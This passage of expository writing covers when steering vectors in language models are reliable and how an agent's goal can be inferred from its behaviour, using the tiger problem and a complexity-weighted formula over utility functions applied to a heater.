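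Such directions don't work equally well for every behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that they are more reliable when the examples used to calculate them give similar directions, and when activity with the behaviour is clearly separated from activity without it. A direction that meets these conditions in one setting could still represent something like a shard that has no influence in other settings.

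The level of belief at which an agent switches actions can also constrain what its goal could be. The counter that solves the tiger problem has no variable for the penalty for meeting the tiger, but its choices reflect that penalty. Suppose an agent with one decision left listens when the evidence supports a belief of 0.85 and opens a door when it supports 0.97. If the prize is worth 10 and listening costs 1, both choices are optimal only if the penalty is between about 63 and 354. This calculation assumes the agent is competent and has the right model of the sounds.

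Researchers can also attribute a goal to the whole policy without looking inside it. *Finding Goals in the World Model* gives a formula for doing this with the operator, and it applies to other agents too. It weighs each possible utility function $U$, which assigns a number to every course of events, by

$$\Pr(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{q(U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $U$, and $q(U)$ is the probability that a random policy would do at least as well as the agent by that standard. If one random policy in 1,000 keeps a room as close to 20 °C as a heater does, the heater's behaviour favours that goal by a factor of 1,000, enough to outweigh about 10 bits of extra complexity.

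The formula avoids the reversed goal that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann, because almost any random policy would do better than the heater at avoiding 20 °C. It does so by assuming that agents tend to be good at getting what they want, so it can treat an agent's mistakes as preferences. If a heater set to 20 °C has a thermometer that reads 1 degree too high, the formula will favour 19 °C as the heater's goal. That goal will correctly predict the heater's behaviour until somebody repairs the thermometer.
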